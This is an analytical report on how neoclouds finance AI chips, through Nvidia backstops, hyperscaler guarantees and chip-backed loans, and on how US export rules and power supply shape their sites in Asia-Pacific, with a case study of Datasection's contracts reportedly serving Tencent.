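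Holders of convertible notes usually have no claim on particular chips, and they can be paid from a deal's cash only after its lenders have received what they are due. That makes the notes riskier than a chip-backed loan, even when both fund the same data centre. In November CoreWeave ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. It expects to rely mostly on deal loans, customer prepayments, credit from equipment sellers and its own cash flow. The principal it must repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11 billion in one quarter.

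### Leases that a hyperscaler guarantees

A young neocloud may be unable to rent a building, let alone borrow for chips. The landlord has to finance construction, and its bank will ask whether the tenant can pay rent for a decade or more. Google solves this problem for Fluidstack by guaranteeing its rent, so the landlord's bank can rely on Google's credit. Google pays nothing upfront, and Fluidstack gets space where it can run Google's chips.

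The guarantee covers only the building. A lender that finances the chips still needs a customer contract, and some contracts are stronger than others. Meta pays CoreWeave only for services it receives, so it can stop paying if the machines are late or fail. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, reportedly leases GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo and must pay even if the equipment breaks down. Cape Fear Advisors contrasts the two contracts, and a lender would clearly prefer SpaceX's.

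Hyperscalers can also guarantee a building's future value. Meta has done this for a data centre venture in Louisiana, with a threshold of about $28 billion. These guarantees cost little while demand is strong, but each one adds to what the hyperscaler could owe. Nishball and colleagues doubt that hyperscalers can back trillions of dollars of other companies' computing, and expect lending to stall if every project needs their backing.

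### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and guarantor

Nvidia has begun to provide the missing guarantees itself. It already supplied neoclouds and owned shares in several when it invested $2 billion in Nebius in March 2026 and another $2 billion in CoreWeave during the first nine months of the year. Under its newer "backstop" programme, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips at an agreed minimum price, usually for six years, if other customers do not. Lenders can then rely on Nvidia's AA credit rating, and the neocloud can rent chips to start-ups that want them for a few months rather than five years.

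Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the minimum. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud charges $6.75 an hour in the first year and the minimum is $3.68. If Nvidia's share of the difference is 40 percent, it receives $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52. Over six years, Nvidia receives about 18 percent of the rent. The neocloud would earn far more without the guarantee, but then it might not get the loan.

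The first announced deals were all in the Asia-Pacific region. SharonAI is to install up to 40,000 GB300 chips in Australia, with guaranteed rent of $4.88 billion over six years, or about $2.33 per chip per hour. After the running costs assumed in the worked example, that would leave about $86,000 per chip to cover an installed cost of $80,000. The lenders would probably get their money back with interest, but the owner would make little or nothing. This fits the programme's design, in which neither side intends to use the guarantee.

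Firmus, which has a much larger project on the Indonesian island of Batam, expects $25 billion to $30 billion from customers over six years. For a 360-megawatt site, that is $12 million to $14 million a year per megawatt, about half of what Nebius's newest contracts bring in. The forecast does not depend on today's high prices lasting, but it allows for few unrented machines.

Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells advice to lenders in this market, describe Nvidia as a kind of central bank for AI. The comparison is somewhat flattering because Nvidia, unlike a central bank, sells the chips that the borrowers buy.

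### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call this arrangement circular. Nvidia invests in a neocloud, which borrows more on the strength of that investment and spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports the sale as revenue, which supports its share price and its ability to invest again. On this view, some of the demand for chips comes from Nvidia's own money and would disappear if Nvidia stopped investing. A downturn would also cut Nvidia's sales, reduce the value of its share investments and require it to pay out on its guarantees, all at once.

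The usual reply is that real customers rent the chips. Meta pays CoreWeave largely out of its advertising revenue and doesn't need investment from Nvidia to do so. Customers have also been willing to pay in advance, and some neoclouds have asked for full payment for a one-year contract before it begins. Nvidia's $2 billion investment is only about 5 percent of CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2026.

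That percentage understates Nvidia's influence, because a neocloud can borrow against new equity. If lenders cover 70 percent of the equipment cost and Nvidia's $2 billion covers the other 30 percent, the investment supports purchases of $6.7 billion, or about 18 percent of CoreWeave's planned spending. This is an upper estimate, since CoreWeave may have used the money for other things. Even so, Nvidia's investment can't explain most of CoreWeave's spending.

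Prepayment is weaker evidence of lasting demand than it looks. An AI start-up may pay for a year's computing with money from investors who are betting on customers it has yet to find, so its payment is little evidence that it can renew. A better measure is the share of their computing bills that AI developers can pay from their own sales. If that share rises as the bills grow, the demand is coming from end users. If it stays low, the financing may be circular, with money coming from venture capital as well as Nvidia.

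Rents on used chips will provide a second test. Companies that need the computing should still want three-year-old machines at a price that covers the remaining debt, whether or not Nvidia is investing at the time. Any payments Nvidia makes under its guarantees would be more direct evidence. In SharonAI's case, Nvidia would pay $4.88 billion if it had to rent everything at the minimum price. The installed cost is about $3.2 billion, at $80,000 a chip, and only part of that is Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia could use the machines for its own research, but the sale would no longer look like one to an independent buyer.

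On present evidence, the charge is weak against CoreWeave's loans backed by Meta and much stronger against clusters that lenders finance because Nvidia has promised to rent them. Those clusters are too new for us to know who will use them.

### When a customer leaves or chips do not arrive

Losing an anchor customer can make the whole loan due. Under CoreWeave's May agreement, a default occurs if the customer contracts behind the loan are terminated in full. Lenders holding more than half of the debt can then demand repayment and take the chips. They can also claim against the parent company, CoreWeave, which has guaranteed this loan unconditionally. CoreWeave's guarantee of the March loan covers only specified "bad acts", so lenders would bear more of the loss on that loan.

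If a contract is suspended, the borrower has more time to replace the customer. It must sign a comparable one within 90 days, or longer if the lenders' agent allows, on terms that still cover the debt. The reserve would pay the interest for that period but only one month of principal, so CoreWeave would probably have to add cash.

When a delivery is blocked, the neocloud may already have paid a deposit on the servers and be liable for rent on the building, but it can't yet borrow the money because the lenders' conditions have not been met. The customer can also cancel. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave allows it to end an order after a 30-day delay caused by events outside CoreWeave's control, and to recover any fees it has prepaid for services not yet delivered. By then CoreWeave may have spent those fees on construction.

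Lenders react well before anyone defaults. In September 2026 Oracle reportedly sent the developer of a New Mexico data centre a notice seeking to defer payments if the site was not ready in 2028. Oracle said such notices do not by themselves establish a delay, but the $18 billion of loans tied to the site were quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, a paper loss of $1.6 billion to $2 billion.

A change in export law can cause either kind of failure. The chips never arrive if the United States refuses a licence for them, and the rent on installed chips stops if it forbids the neocloud to serve the customer. Under terms like those of the May agreement, a legal order suspending the contract would start a 90-day grace period for finding a replacement, which is separate from the 90-day licence deadline in the remote access rule. If the contract became invalid altogether, the loan could go into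 default without that grace period.

Export law also affects how much lenders can recover if a borrower defaults. Chips they seize remain subject to US rules, and a company headquartered in China that would have paid the most for them may be unable to get a licence. The lenders would then have to sell or rent the chips to fewer customers, possibly while other owners were selling for the same reason.

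The danger is small for a loan on an American data centre that serves Meta, but much greater for a loan on a site abroad where one Chinese-headquartered customer pays most of the rent, no matter how good that customer's credit is. An Nvidia guarantee might replace the lost rent, since Nvidia could become the customer, but it would help little if the neocloud had never been allowed to install the chips.

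## Why neoclouds put chips in Japan, Australia and other countries

Before ordering chips, a neocloud needs a site with electricity, a building, and a customer who will accept the location. If the site is outside the United States, the chips must also be allowed into the country. Few places meet all these conditions. Singapore has excellent network connections but little spare power. The Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride away, has room for a very large campus, but since November 2026 most foreign buyers have needed a US licence to bring advanced chips there.

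The choice of country also depends on whether customers want to train models or serve them. Training a model means running large amounts of data through thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Serving means using the finished model to answer requests as they arrive. A training customer mostly wants a lot of power in one place, while a serving customer may pay more for a smaller site near its users.

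### Power, and how soon it arrives

Access to energy is the data centre industry's most immediate problem in Asia Pacific, according to Deloitte's *Powering Asia Pacific's data centre boom*, which draws on interviews with data centre owners, operators and equipment makers. The United States has the same problem. Shortages of power and grid connections have slowed building in Virginia and Oregon, and North American utilities quote four to seven years for a new connection, which can be longer than a chip's working life.

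The wait for electricity usually matters more than its price. The earlier example of a chip that breaks even at $3.44 an hour assumed electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Tripling that to 21 cents, roughly what a Singapore household pays, raises the break-even price by 9 percent, to $3.75. On a 100-megawatt site, the extra electricity costs about $120 million a year. At the prices in Nebius's newest contracts, the same site would earn more than $1.1 billion a year after hardware, interest and running costs, with electricity at 7 cents. A neocloud would therefore do well to accept the higher electricity price if it could start a year sooner.

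Cheap power matters more to a neocloud that charges less. The Australian company Firmus plans to install 170,000 Nvidia chips in Batam, Indonesia, by early 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia partners with Firmus Technologies to power AI-infrastructure* (2026). Firmus expects $25 billion to $30 billion from customers over six years, which is only $2.80 to $3.36 per chip per hour. Paying 21 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity instead of 7 would take another 8 to 10 percent of that revenue.

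Training can move to wherever power is available. Deloitte notes that carrying data to users by fibre is sometimes cheaper than carrying electricity to a data centre over new lines. It also recommends shifting heavy computing to hours when renewable power is cheap, but this suits neoclouds poorly because idling a chip for an hour saves about 14 cents of electricity at the example's price and loses up to $5.71 in rent.

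Deloitte projects that electricity demand will grow by 7 percent in Japan between 2024 and 2035, compared with almost 50 percent on Australia's main grid and 60 percent in Southeast Asia. This suggests that there will be less competition for new supply in Japan. National totals are a poor guide to individual sites, however, because a substation outside Tokyo can be full while another region has spare power.

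### Space in existing buildings

Renting space in a finished building avoids the wait for construction and often for a grid connection. Such space is common in Southeast Asia. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that 84 percent of the region's data centres are colocation sites, which rent space to other companies, while in the United States companies that built for their own use hold 48 percent of working capacity. In Sydney, the Japanese neocloud Datasection planned to switch on its first chips nine months after agreeing to rent space in an existing building, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026).

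The size of colocation sites limits this approach. Deloitte puts a typical site at 5 to 50 megawatts, enough for roughly 2,500 to 25,000 current chips. That would suit a company serving users in one city or training a modest model, but Firmus's Batam campus needs 360 megawatts. Older halls may also lack the power and cooling that AI racks need, in which case the landlord has to refit them.

Developers are also building new data centres to rent out. At the end of 2025, Structure Research reported that work had started on a 70-megawatt data centre in Osaka and a 28-megawatt one in central Tokyo. A neocloud that reserves space in such a building still has to wait for it to be finished, but the landlord handles the land and the grid connection.

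### Distance and climate

Network delay matters when serving a model to users but hardly at all when training one. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 78 milliseconds to go from Tokyo to Sydney and back. Real cable routes are longer than the straight line, and congestion adds more delay. Someone reading a chatbot's answer, which can take several seconds to write, will hardly notice. In a voice conversation, the delay adds to the other pauses, and a program that calls a model hundreds of times in a row incurs the delay on every call.

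During training, chips constantly exchange results and need very fast links to one another, so customers want them in one building or campus. The distance from the chips to the customer's office matters little. Sending 100 terabytes of data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, a small part of a training run that lasts weeks. A Japanese developer could therefore train its model in Australia and serve it from Tokyo.

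Climate affects how much electricity a data center uses for cooling. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness, a facility's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. Deloitte gives a range of 1.3 to 1.7 for colocation sites. If a chip and its share of the networking draw 1.5 kilowatts, a site at 1.7 spends about 4 cents an hour more to run them than a site at 1.3, at the example's electricity price.

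Efficiency matters more when the grid connection is fixed, because the efficient site can run about 31 percent more chips on the same supply. A cooler climate can account for at most that gain. Deloitte attributes much of the range in efficiency to tenants' differing equipment, and liquid-cooled racks can be cooled with fairly warm water. Cool places still have some appeal. Firmus has planned a campus in Tasmania, which has mild summers and gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric dams.

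### Subsidies and data kept in the country

The Japanese government subsidizes AI computing built in Japan. In April 2024 its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry promised up to ¥72.5 billion, then about $470 million, to five companies building AI computing services. Sakura Internet, a hosting company that now rents out Nvidia chips, was to receive up to ¥50.1 billion towards an investment of about ¥100 billion. The telephone company KDDI could claim up to ¥10.2 billion, and Highreso, which specializes in renting out GPUs, up to ¥7.7 billion. The rest was for GMO Internet and Rutilea. A month later the ministry promised SoftBank up to ¥42.1 billion.

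A grant of that size can outweigh every cost difference discussed so far. If the government paid half the installed cost in the worked example, the break-even price would fall from $3.44 to $2.10 an hour. That saving of $1.34 is about four times the saving from cutting the electricity price from 21 cents to 7. The ministry made the grants under an economic security law to give Japanese developers a supply of computing inside Japan. A second programme, GENIAC, helps those developers pay for the computing they use to train models, so the state also supports the neoclouds' customers. Datasection was not among the six companies that received the grants.

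Some customers, such as hospitals, banks and government departments, want their data to stay in the country even if a foreign site would be cheaper. Deloitte lists this demand, along with AI, among five forces behind the region's growth in data centres. It favours local sites for serving models to users, because users' questions may contain private records. It can also matter for training, for example if a hospital wants to adapt a model using patients' files. A company training on public web pages doesn't have this reason to use a local site.

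In December 2025, OpenAI signed a preliminary agreement with the Australian data centre landlord NEXTDC for what the two call a sovereign AI campus in Sydney, according to Structure Research. "Sovereign" here mainly means that the machines are in Australia. OpenAI is an American company, so a customer worried about US law would still have to check who runs the service.

### Getting US chips into the country

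Before November 2026, the US in practice had no country-based licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent to Japan or Australia. Both are in Country Group A:5, an EAR list of close American allies. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences worldwide on paper, but the US government never enforced it. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that even this rule had an exception for 18 allies and partners, including Japan and Australia.

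Malaysia and Singapore were just as open in practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the November rule as restoring licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adding them for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Japan and Australia are not among the five. Their advantage over Southeast Asia is therefore new, but they already had one over the United Arab Emirates, which is in group D:4.

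The advantage also depends on who owns the neocloud and who rents from it. An Australian neocloud serving a Japanese bank can install chips in Tokyo without a country licence but now needs one in Malaysia. CoreWeave could use either site because US-headquartered companies are exempt in the five countries if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A neocloud that rents a large amount of computing to a Chinese-headquartered company needs a licence in both places.

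Since November 2023, chips for a company headquartered in China have needed a licence even if they go to a branch in another country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by opening an office in Osaka. But a Japanese-owned neocloud could buy the chips and rent them out, which is one reason Chinese customers looked for foreign suppliers.

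A country's favoured status can also change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) allows the Commerce Secretary to add more countries after consulting other officials, and warns that the United States may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. A neocloud in Japan that hides a Chinese customer could in principle make it harder for its competitors to import chips.

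### Five countries compared

The power prices below are rounded 2025 averages. The American price is what industrial customers pay, and Malaysia's is the regulated average tariff from July. Singapore's is the household tariff late in the year, so a large data centre there would probably pay less. The Japanese and Australian prices are wholesale and exclude the grid charges a data centre must also pay. The capacity figures are examples of scale, not national totals. Those for Japan, Singapore and Malaysia come from Structure Research, and Australia's comes from ServerNews' *NVIDIA расширит присутствие в Австралии благодаря облачным партнёрам* (2026).

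| Country | Power price, US cents per kilowatt-hour | Capacity | Country licence for advanced chips before 19 November 2026 | Country licence since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7–8, wholesale | 70 MW under construction at one Osaka site | None in practice | None |
| Australia | About 6, wholesale | Up to 2,000 MW of building by 2027 | None in practice | None |
| Singapore | About 21, household | 200 MW offered to developers in December 2025 | None in practice | Required, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies |
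| Malaysia | About 11, regulated | 16 MW in the last of four buildings at one Cyberjaya campus | None in practice | Required, with the same exemption |
| United States | 8–9, industrial | More than 850 MW in CoreWeave's data centres alone at the end of 2025 | No export | No export |

Electricity costs more in Japan than in the United States once grid charges are added, so price alone would not lead a neocloud to put chips there. Malaysia's tariff is moderate. The United States has attractive power prices and chip supply, and its main drawback is the wait for a grid connection. Australia's wholesale power is cheap for the region, but its price varies a great deal by season and time of day, so a neocloud would want a long-term supply contract before promising a customer a fixed rent.

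Singapore's government rations data-centre space even though customers are willing to pay for more. Its 200-megawatt allocation would power about 100,000 current chips if all of it went to AI, fewer than Firmus plans for Batam alone. Much of the demand that Singapore cannot house has moved to Malaysia and Indonesia, but chip shipments to both countries now need licences as well.

### Neoclouds with local and American customers

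Firmus is the clearest case of an Asia-Pacific neocloud that does not depend on Chinese demand. It rents Nvidia chips to Meta and OpenAI from several sites in the region, according to *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026). Its agreement with Nvidia is also meant to attract emerging AI firms by giving them cheaper access to computing, according to *Australia's Firmus Technologies strikes AI access deal with Nvidia* (Murdoch, 2026).

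Firmus has good customers but still has trouble raising money. In October 2026 it shelved a $5 billion share sale and turned to private investors, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps $5 billion Australian IPO on poor demand* (2026). The company blamed market conditions. Sean thinks its plans are stuck at paying for the chips, and neither a cool climate nor an easy import licence will help much with that.

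SharonAI's planned 40,000 chips in Australia are also meant for ordinary commercial demand, and Nvidia's guarantee makes start-ups the most likely customers. The project is small compared with what Nvidia expects across the country. ServerNews reports that Nvidia is working with cloud companies and property developers to secure land, power and finished buildings there, for construction that could reach 2 gigawatts by 2027.

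IREN is based in Sydney but built up its business in British Columbia and Texas, where it had found power for bitcoin mining. Its choice is good evidence that electricity can matter more than nationality or closeness to home when a neocloud decides where to put its chips.

In Japan, the companies with government grants give the best evidence of local demand. Sakura Internet sells to Japanese businesses and researchers, and in 2023 the government conditionally chose it as a supplier for its own shared cloud, which had until then used only American companies. Not all of these customers need thousands of chips, and some of the demand exists because the state subsidises it, but it still comes from Japan. Datasection, by contrast, has grown by earning nearly all its AI revenue through one intermediary, and its largest customer is reportedly the Chinese technology company Tencent.

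### How far export law explains the pattern

Export law is a much better explanation of why Chinese companies rent chips abroad than of why a neocloud chose Osaka over Malaysia. Until November 2026 the same chips could enter either place without a country licence, so something other than the countries' status under export law must have settled the choice.

Garcia Herrero reports that two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia, which leaves at most a third for Japan, Australia, Europe and everywhere else. She estimates that 32 percent of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant, and more than 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. The regional figure could reach 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. These figures cover all kinds of data centres, so the share for AI chips may be higher or lower.

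Sydney is an odd choice for serving users in China. It is almost 8,000 kilometres from Shanghai, about six times as far as Osaka, and a round trip over fibre takes at least 78 milliseconds, compared with about 14 for Osaka. A Chinese customer that rents chips in Sydney probably wants them for training or for users outside China, or chose Sydney because chips were available there when it needed them.

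Export law arguably deserves more weight, because a neocloud signs contracts for several years and has to guess at future rules as well as follow current ones. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 but never enforced, set looser limits on chip exports to Japan and Australia than to Malaysia and Singapore. A cautious lender could have taken that as a warning and preferred Tokyo to Malaysia or Singapore at the same price.

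Firmus's decision is some evidence against this. It announced its Batam project with Nvidia as its partner in June 2026, when that warning had been public for nearly a year and a half. Both companies must have known that the US government was worried about chips passing through Southeast Asia, so they either thought a licence requirement was unlikely or thought the site was worth the risk.

Power, available buildings and local demand therefore explain most of what neoclouds had planned in Japan and Australia by the autumn of 2026. Subsidies also matter a good deal in Japan, and American customers matter more in Australia. The new rule cannot have caused Nvidia's Australian plans, which date from September, two months before it, but expectation of the rule may have helped.

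Export law will probably matter more from now on, at least for non-American neoclouds whose customers are not Chinese. They can still fill a data hall in Tokyo or Sydney with chips without a country licence. American hyperscalers have less reason to move, and Garcia Herrero suggests watching whether they take over the data centre space that Chinese tenants leave in Southeast Asia.

Firmus, an Australian company, will be an early test because it is due to start installing chips in Batam in the first quarter of 2027. The exemption described by Morrison Foerster covers US-headquartered companies that are the chips' final recipients or users. Whether Firmus needs a licence could depend on whether an American customer that only rents the chips over a network counts as their user.

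## Datasection, Tencent and the data centres in Osaka and Sydney

Datasection, a small listed company in Tokyo, started renting out AI chips in September 2025. That December, the Financial Times and Barron's reported that its customer was the Chinese technology company Tencent. Datasection's stock-exchange filings support much of that reporting. They also show that the chips in use at the time belonged to another company, and that Datasection has since given up the contract that produced nearly all its revenue.

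### From shop cameras to AI chips

Datasection was founded in 2000 and for most of its history analysed social media posts and shoppers' behaviour in Japan, Chile and Colombia, according to Stock Analysis' *Datasection Inc. (TYO:3905)*. In the year to March 2025 it had sales of ¥2.9 billion, about $20 million, and made its third net loss in a row, according to its annual securities report (2025).

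Datasection's first attempt at an AI data centre failed. In June 2024 it opened talks with the American server maker Supermicro, the electronics company Sharp and KDDI about filling a former Sharp factory near Osaka with Nvidia machines, as it announced in *AI データセンター構築に向けた４社間基本合意のお知らせ* (2024). The talks ended that December, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discussions Based on the Basic Agreement* (2024).

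Seven months later, Datasection had agreed to buy 625 servers with 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips for a planned site in Osaka Prefecture, according to its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025). The customer, which Datasection described only as one of the world's largest cloud providers, would pay $406 million over three years. The B200 and the later B300 both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

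A contract for Sydney followed in October, worth $800 million over three years. In December Datasection switched that site to B300 chips and raised the price to $891 million, plus $74 million for setup, according to its *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025). The Taiwanese company Inventec was to supply 1,250 servers with a total of 10,000 chips, as Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*.

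Both figures in the press match these filings. The 15,000 Blackwell chips are the 5,000 for Osaka plus the 10,000 for Sydney, and the $1.2 billion is roughly the sum of $406 million and the original $800 million. With the December revision, the total was already $1.37 billion. Neither press figure includes another contract with the same customer, which ran on chips that Datasection did not own. According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026), that contract began in September 2025 because the customer wanted capacity sooner than Datasection could build it.

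| Contract | Chips | Price | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, July 2025 | 5,000 B200, later 5,080 B300 | $406 million over three years | Late, with servers arriving |
| Sydney, October 2025 | 10,000 B300 | $891 million over three years, plus $74 million for setup | Late |
| Partner's chips, September 2025 | Owned by an unnamed overseas company | $33.2 million a month in early 2026 | Cancelled from 1 April 2026 |

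The prices are not especially high. The Japanese contract works out to $3.09 per chip per hour and the Sydney one to $3.39, or $3.67 with the setup fee spread over three years. In the earlier example, a neocloud needed $4.36 per chip per hour to recover its whole investment in three years with all its capacity sold.

Datasection's 635 servers for Japan cost about $325 million, or $64,000 a chip, according to Washinmura's *Data Section Strengthens Collaboration with Compal for Building State-of-the-Art AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-made version of a company press release. If the change of chip didn't affect the rent, three years of rent would exceed the cost of the servers by $81 million. Running costs over those years would be about $90 million at the example's rates. Datasection therefore needs two more years of rent, and the contract lets it extend for that long at its own discretion.

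### The contract chain

The partner contract involved the most intermediaries. Datasection bought computing time from the unnamed overseas company through a Tokyo firm called Inno Japan, and sold it at a margin to the customer through another Tokyo firm, NowNaw Japan. NowNaw set up Inno Japan, and by August 2026 the same person, Yuki Azuma, represented both.

| Role | Japan and Sydney contracts | Partner contract | Who has identified it |
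|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Compal for Japan, Inventec for Sydney | Unnamed | Datasection |
| Chip owner | Datasection, on delivery | Unnamed overseas company | Datasection |
| Data centre | A facility in Inzai, near Tokyo, and an unnamed operator's in Sydney | Unnamed | Datasection, in part |
| Intermediary | NowNaw Japan | Inno Japan and NowNaw Japan | Datasection |
| End user | Tencent | Tencent | Unnamed sources in the press |

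NowNaw was founded in October 2022 and has share capital of ¥10 million, roughly $60,000. Reika Omi owned 90 percent of it when Datasection signed the contracts, and Azuma held that stake by August 2026. Datasection has no shares in NowNaw and keeps NowNaw's finances confidential. It also pays NowNaw to develop its cluster software and help run its data centres, so if it broke with NowNaw, it would lose an operator as well as its route to the customer.

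### The evidence that the customer is Tencent

The Financial Times, in a passage that Wccftech reproduces, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Tencent was the customer that had more than $1.2 billion of contracts and dealt with Datasection through a third party. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* says that Barron's relied on a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings. It is unclear whether the two newspapers shared a source.

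According to Asianet Newsable, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told Barron's "I don't say yes; I don't say no". Confidentiality terms would explain that answer whoever the customer was. Nvidia did not dispute the account. It replied that the export rules are designed to let approved firms build and run clouds outside controlled countries.

Datasection's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) lists revenue from NowNaw, a Tokyo company, under "Asia" rather than "Japan". If Datasection sorts revenue by the final customer's location, that customer is elsewhere in Asia. Datasection could also have sorted by the location of the servers, so the entry is consistent with the customer being Tencent but doesn't prove it. Tencent is probably the final customer, though the identification still relies on unnamed sources.

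The reported location is less convincing. Benzinga (2025), summarising the Financial Times, reports that Tencent was using B200 chips that Datasection owned and ran in the Osaka area. But at the end of March 2026, all of Datasection's property and equipment was worth ¥5 billion (about $31 million), most of it unfinished construction. Five thousand Blackwell chips would have cost several times that total. In the year to that date, Datasection also paid ¥25.2 billion in fees to use servers. Any chips the customer was using in December 2025 therefore almost certainly belonged to the partner, wherever they were located.

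Datasection moved the project from Osaka to Inzai before opening a site in Osaka, because the customer wanted less network delay, according to Datasection's *固定資産（NVIDIA 製 B300 を搭載した GPU サーバー）の取得に関するお知らせ* (2026). Inzai is farther from China than Osaka is, so the customer presumably wanted to be close to users or other machines around Tokyo. This suggests the servers are meant more for serving models than for training them. They began to arrive in August 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *データセクションによる「B300」GPU搭載サーバーの搬入開始を報じた週刊DC Watchの記事が先週の1位* (2026).

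### The ¥79.9 billion that went away

NowNaw accounted for ¥30.5 billion, or 91 percent, of Datasection's ¥33.6 billion of sales in the year to March 2026. Datasection's profit depended on NowNaw even more. The company had an operating loss of ¥332 million over the first nine months, according to Japan IR's *FY March 2026 Q3 Financial Summary [Japanese GAAP] (Consolidated)* (2026), but finished the year with an operating profit of ¥3.5 billion. The last quarter therefore produced an operating profit of about ¥3.9 billion, after the customer agreed in January to pay more for the partner's chips.

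In May 2026 Datasection forecast sales of ¥162.2 billion for the year to March 2027, nearly five times the previous year's. It expected ¥79.9 billion from the partner contract, plus ¥15.9 billion for the Japanese site and ¥34.2 billion for Sydney from the same customer. That customer would therefore provide ¥130 billion, or 80 percent of the forecast. At the rate the customer had been paying from January to March, the partner contract would have produced only about ¥64 billion, so Datasection must have expected the customer to take much more capacity.

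On 14 August Datasection announced that it had withdrawn from the partner contract, effective 1 April. NowNaw agreed to pay it $35 million, or ¥5.6 billion, for arranging the business. The two companies based the fee on the gross profit they expected over the remaining 18 months. At the previous year's margin of about 17 percent, Datasection would have earned roughly $104 million over those months. Either the margin was about to shrink or Datasection gave up a large part of it to avoid the risk. The second explanation is plausible, because the notice mentions the risks that NowNaw bears towards the customer. The fee also suggests that NowNaw may have continued to serve the customer without Datasection.

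Datasection attributed the withdrawal only to "various circumstances", which could have included US policy. Its *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Quarter of the Fiscal Year* (2026), published the same day, says that the United States clarified its ultimate-parent test for chip licences in May. Datasection also expected a suspended US rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies to return in November. But a thin margin and an unusually weak counterparty would have been enough reason to withdraw.

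Datasection did not lower its forecast. Without the partner contract, and with the fee added, the forecast comes to about ¥88 billion, so the company would have to find about ¥74 billion from new orders by the end of March 2027. It had also just postponed full operation in Japan, Australia and Thailand. Each month that the Japanese and Sydney sites are both late costs about $36 million in rent. Datasection says its other prospects will fill the gap, which is hard to believe on that timetable. Without the fee, it would have made an operating loss of about ¥735 million in the quarter to June.

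The Thai project would at least bring in a different buyer. Datasection plans to put 4,696 B200 chips near Bangkok for a US-based customer, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. But the May forecast already included ¥15.9 billion from that site, so it cannot help fill the gap. Datasection has also signed a memorandum with a company in the United Arab Emirates about a data centre of 150 to 180 megawatts, though this is a more distant prospect (Japan IR, *Notice Regarding Signing of Memorandum of Understanding for AI Infrastructure Development*, 2026). It is selling its South American shop-analytics business to that unit's managers for $6.7 million, which leaves it with less other business to rely on.

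### Paying for the servers

Datasection had almost no debt at the end of June 2026, because it had not yet paid for most of its chips. It owed banks and other lenders about $3 million and had less than $5 million in cash. The Compal servers cost $325 million, and Inventec's 10,000 chips would cost about $640 million at the same price per chip.

The May forecast suggests that Datasection planned to fill that gap by borrowing about $1 billion, which is close to the likely price of the servers for Japan and Sydney. The forecast includes ¥12.3 billion of costs between operating profit and ordinary profit, a Japanese measure that also takes in interest. The $1 billion estimate assumes that nearly all of those costs are interest, charged at 10 percent over nine months.

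A lender would find this loan hard to judge. The rent comes from a company whose name Datasection cannot publish, through NowNaw, a firm with almost no capital of its own. A bank could ask for the name in confidence, but if the company were Chinese, the bank would have to consider whether the United States might stop the rent. Payment through NowNaw has also been slow. Customers owed Datasection ¥11.2 billion at the end of March, a third of the year's sales, and its operations used ¥4.9 billion of cash even though it reported a profit for the year.

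So far the money has come from shareholders. In September 2025 Datasection issued warrants, which let the holder buy new shares at a fixed price. They could raise up to ¥55.8 billion, according to a securities filing (2025). By mid-August 2026 they had raised about ¥17.5 billion, and the number of shares had more than doubled since March 2025. The remaining ¥38 billion or so (about $240 million) would not cover even the Compal order.

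### Since 19 November 2026

The arrangement was lawful when the parties made it, because US rules then controlled where the chips went but not who used them remotely. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) also describes the deal as lawful and reports that it worried US lawmakers. Under the remote access rule, renting either site to a Chinese-headquartered company would require a licence, because both would be far above the size threshold.

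If the customer is Tencent, Datasection needs US permission for both contracts on its own chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) explains that the rule is aimed at the restricted users themselves, so the Japanese intermediary is unlikely to help. If permission were refused, Datasection would still have to pay for two data halls and 15,000 chips. It could look for other tenants, and replacing the rent would take $3.09 to $3.39 an hour, which is not an exceptional price. But finding them would take time, and Datasection has little cash to cover its costs until then.

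Datasection has made no known public statement about the rule since it took effect. Its half-year results were due in mid-November, probably too early to cover a rule that BIS announced on the 16th. Its last known comment on US policy was in August, when it promised to monitor the regulations and respond.

There is also no known announcement that Sydney has opened. When Datasection agreed to use the building, it expected to start with 15 megawatts before the end of 2025 (Datasection, 2025). It later moved the start to March 2026 and then, blaming late equipment, to July. In August it postponed full operation again. Some machines may have been running by then, but the plan to reach 40 megawatts by January 2027, reported by w.media, looks unachievable.

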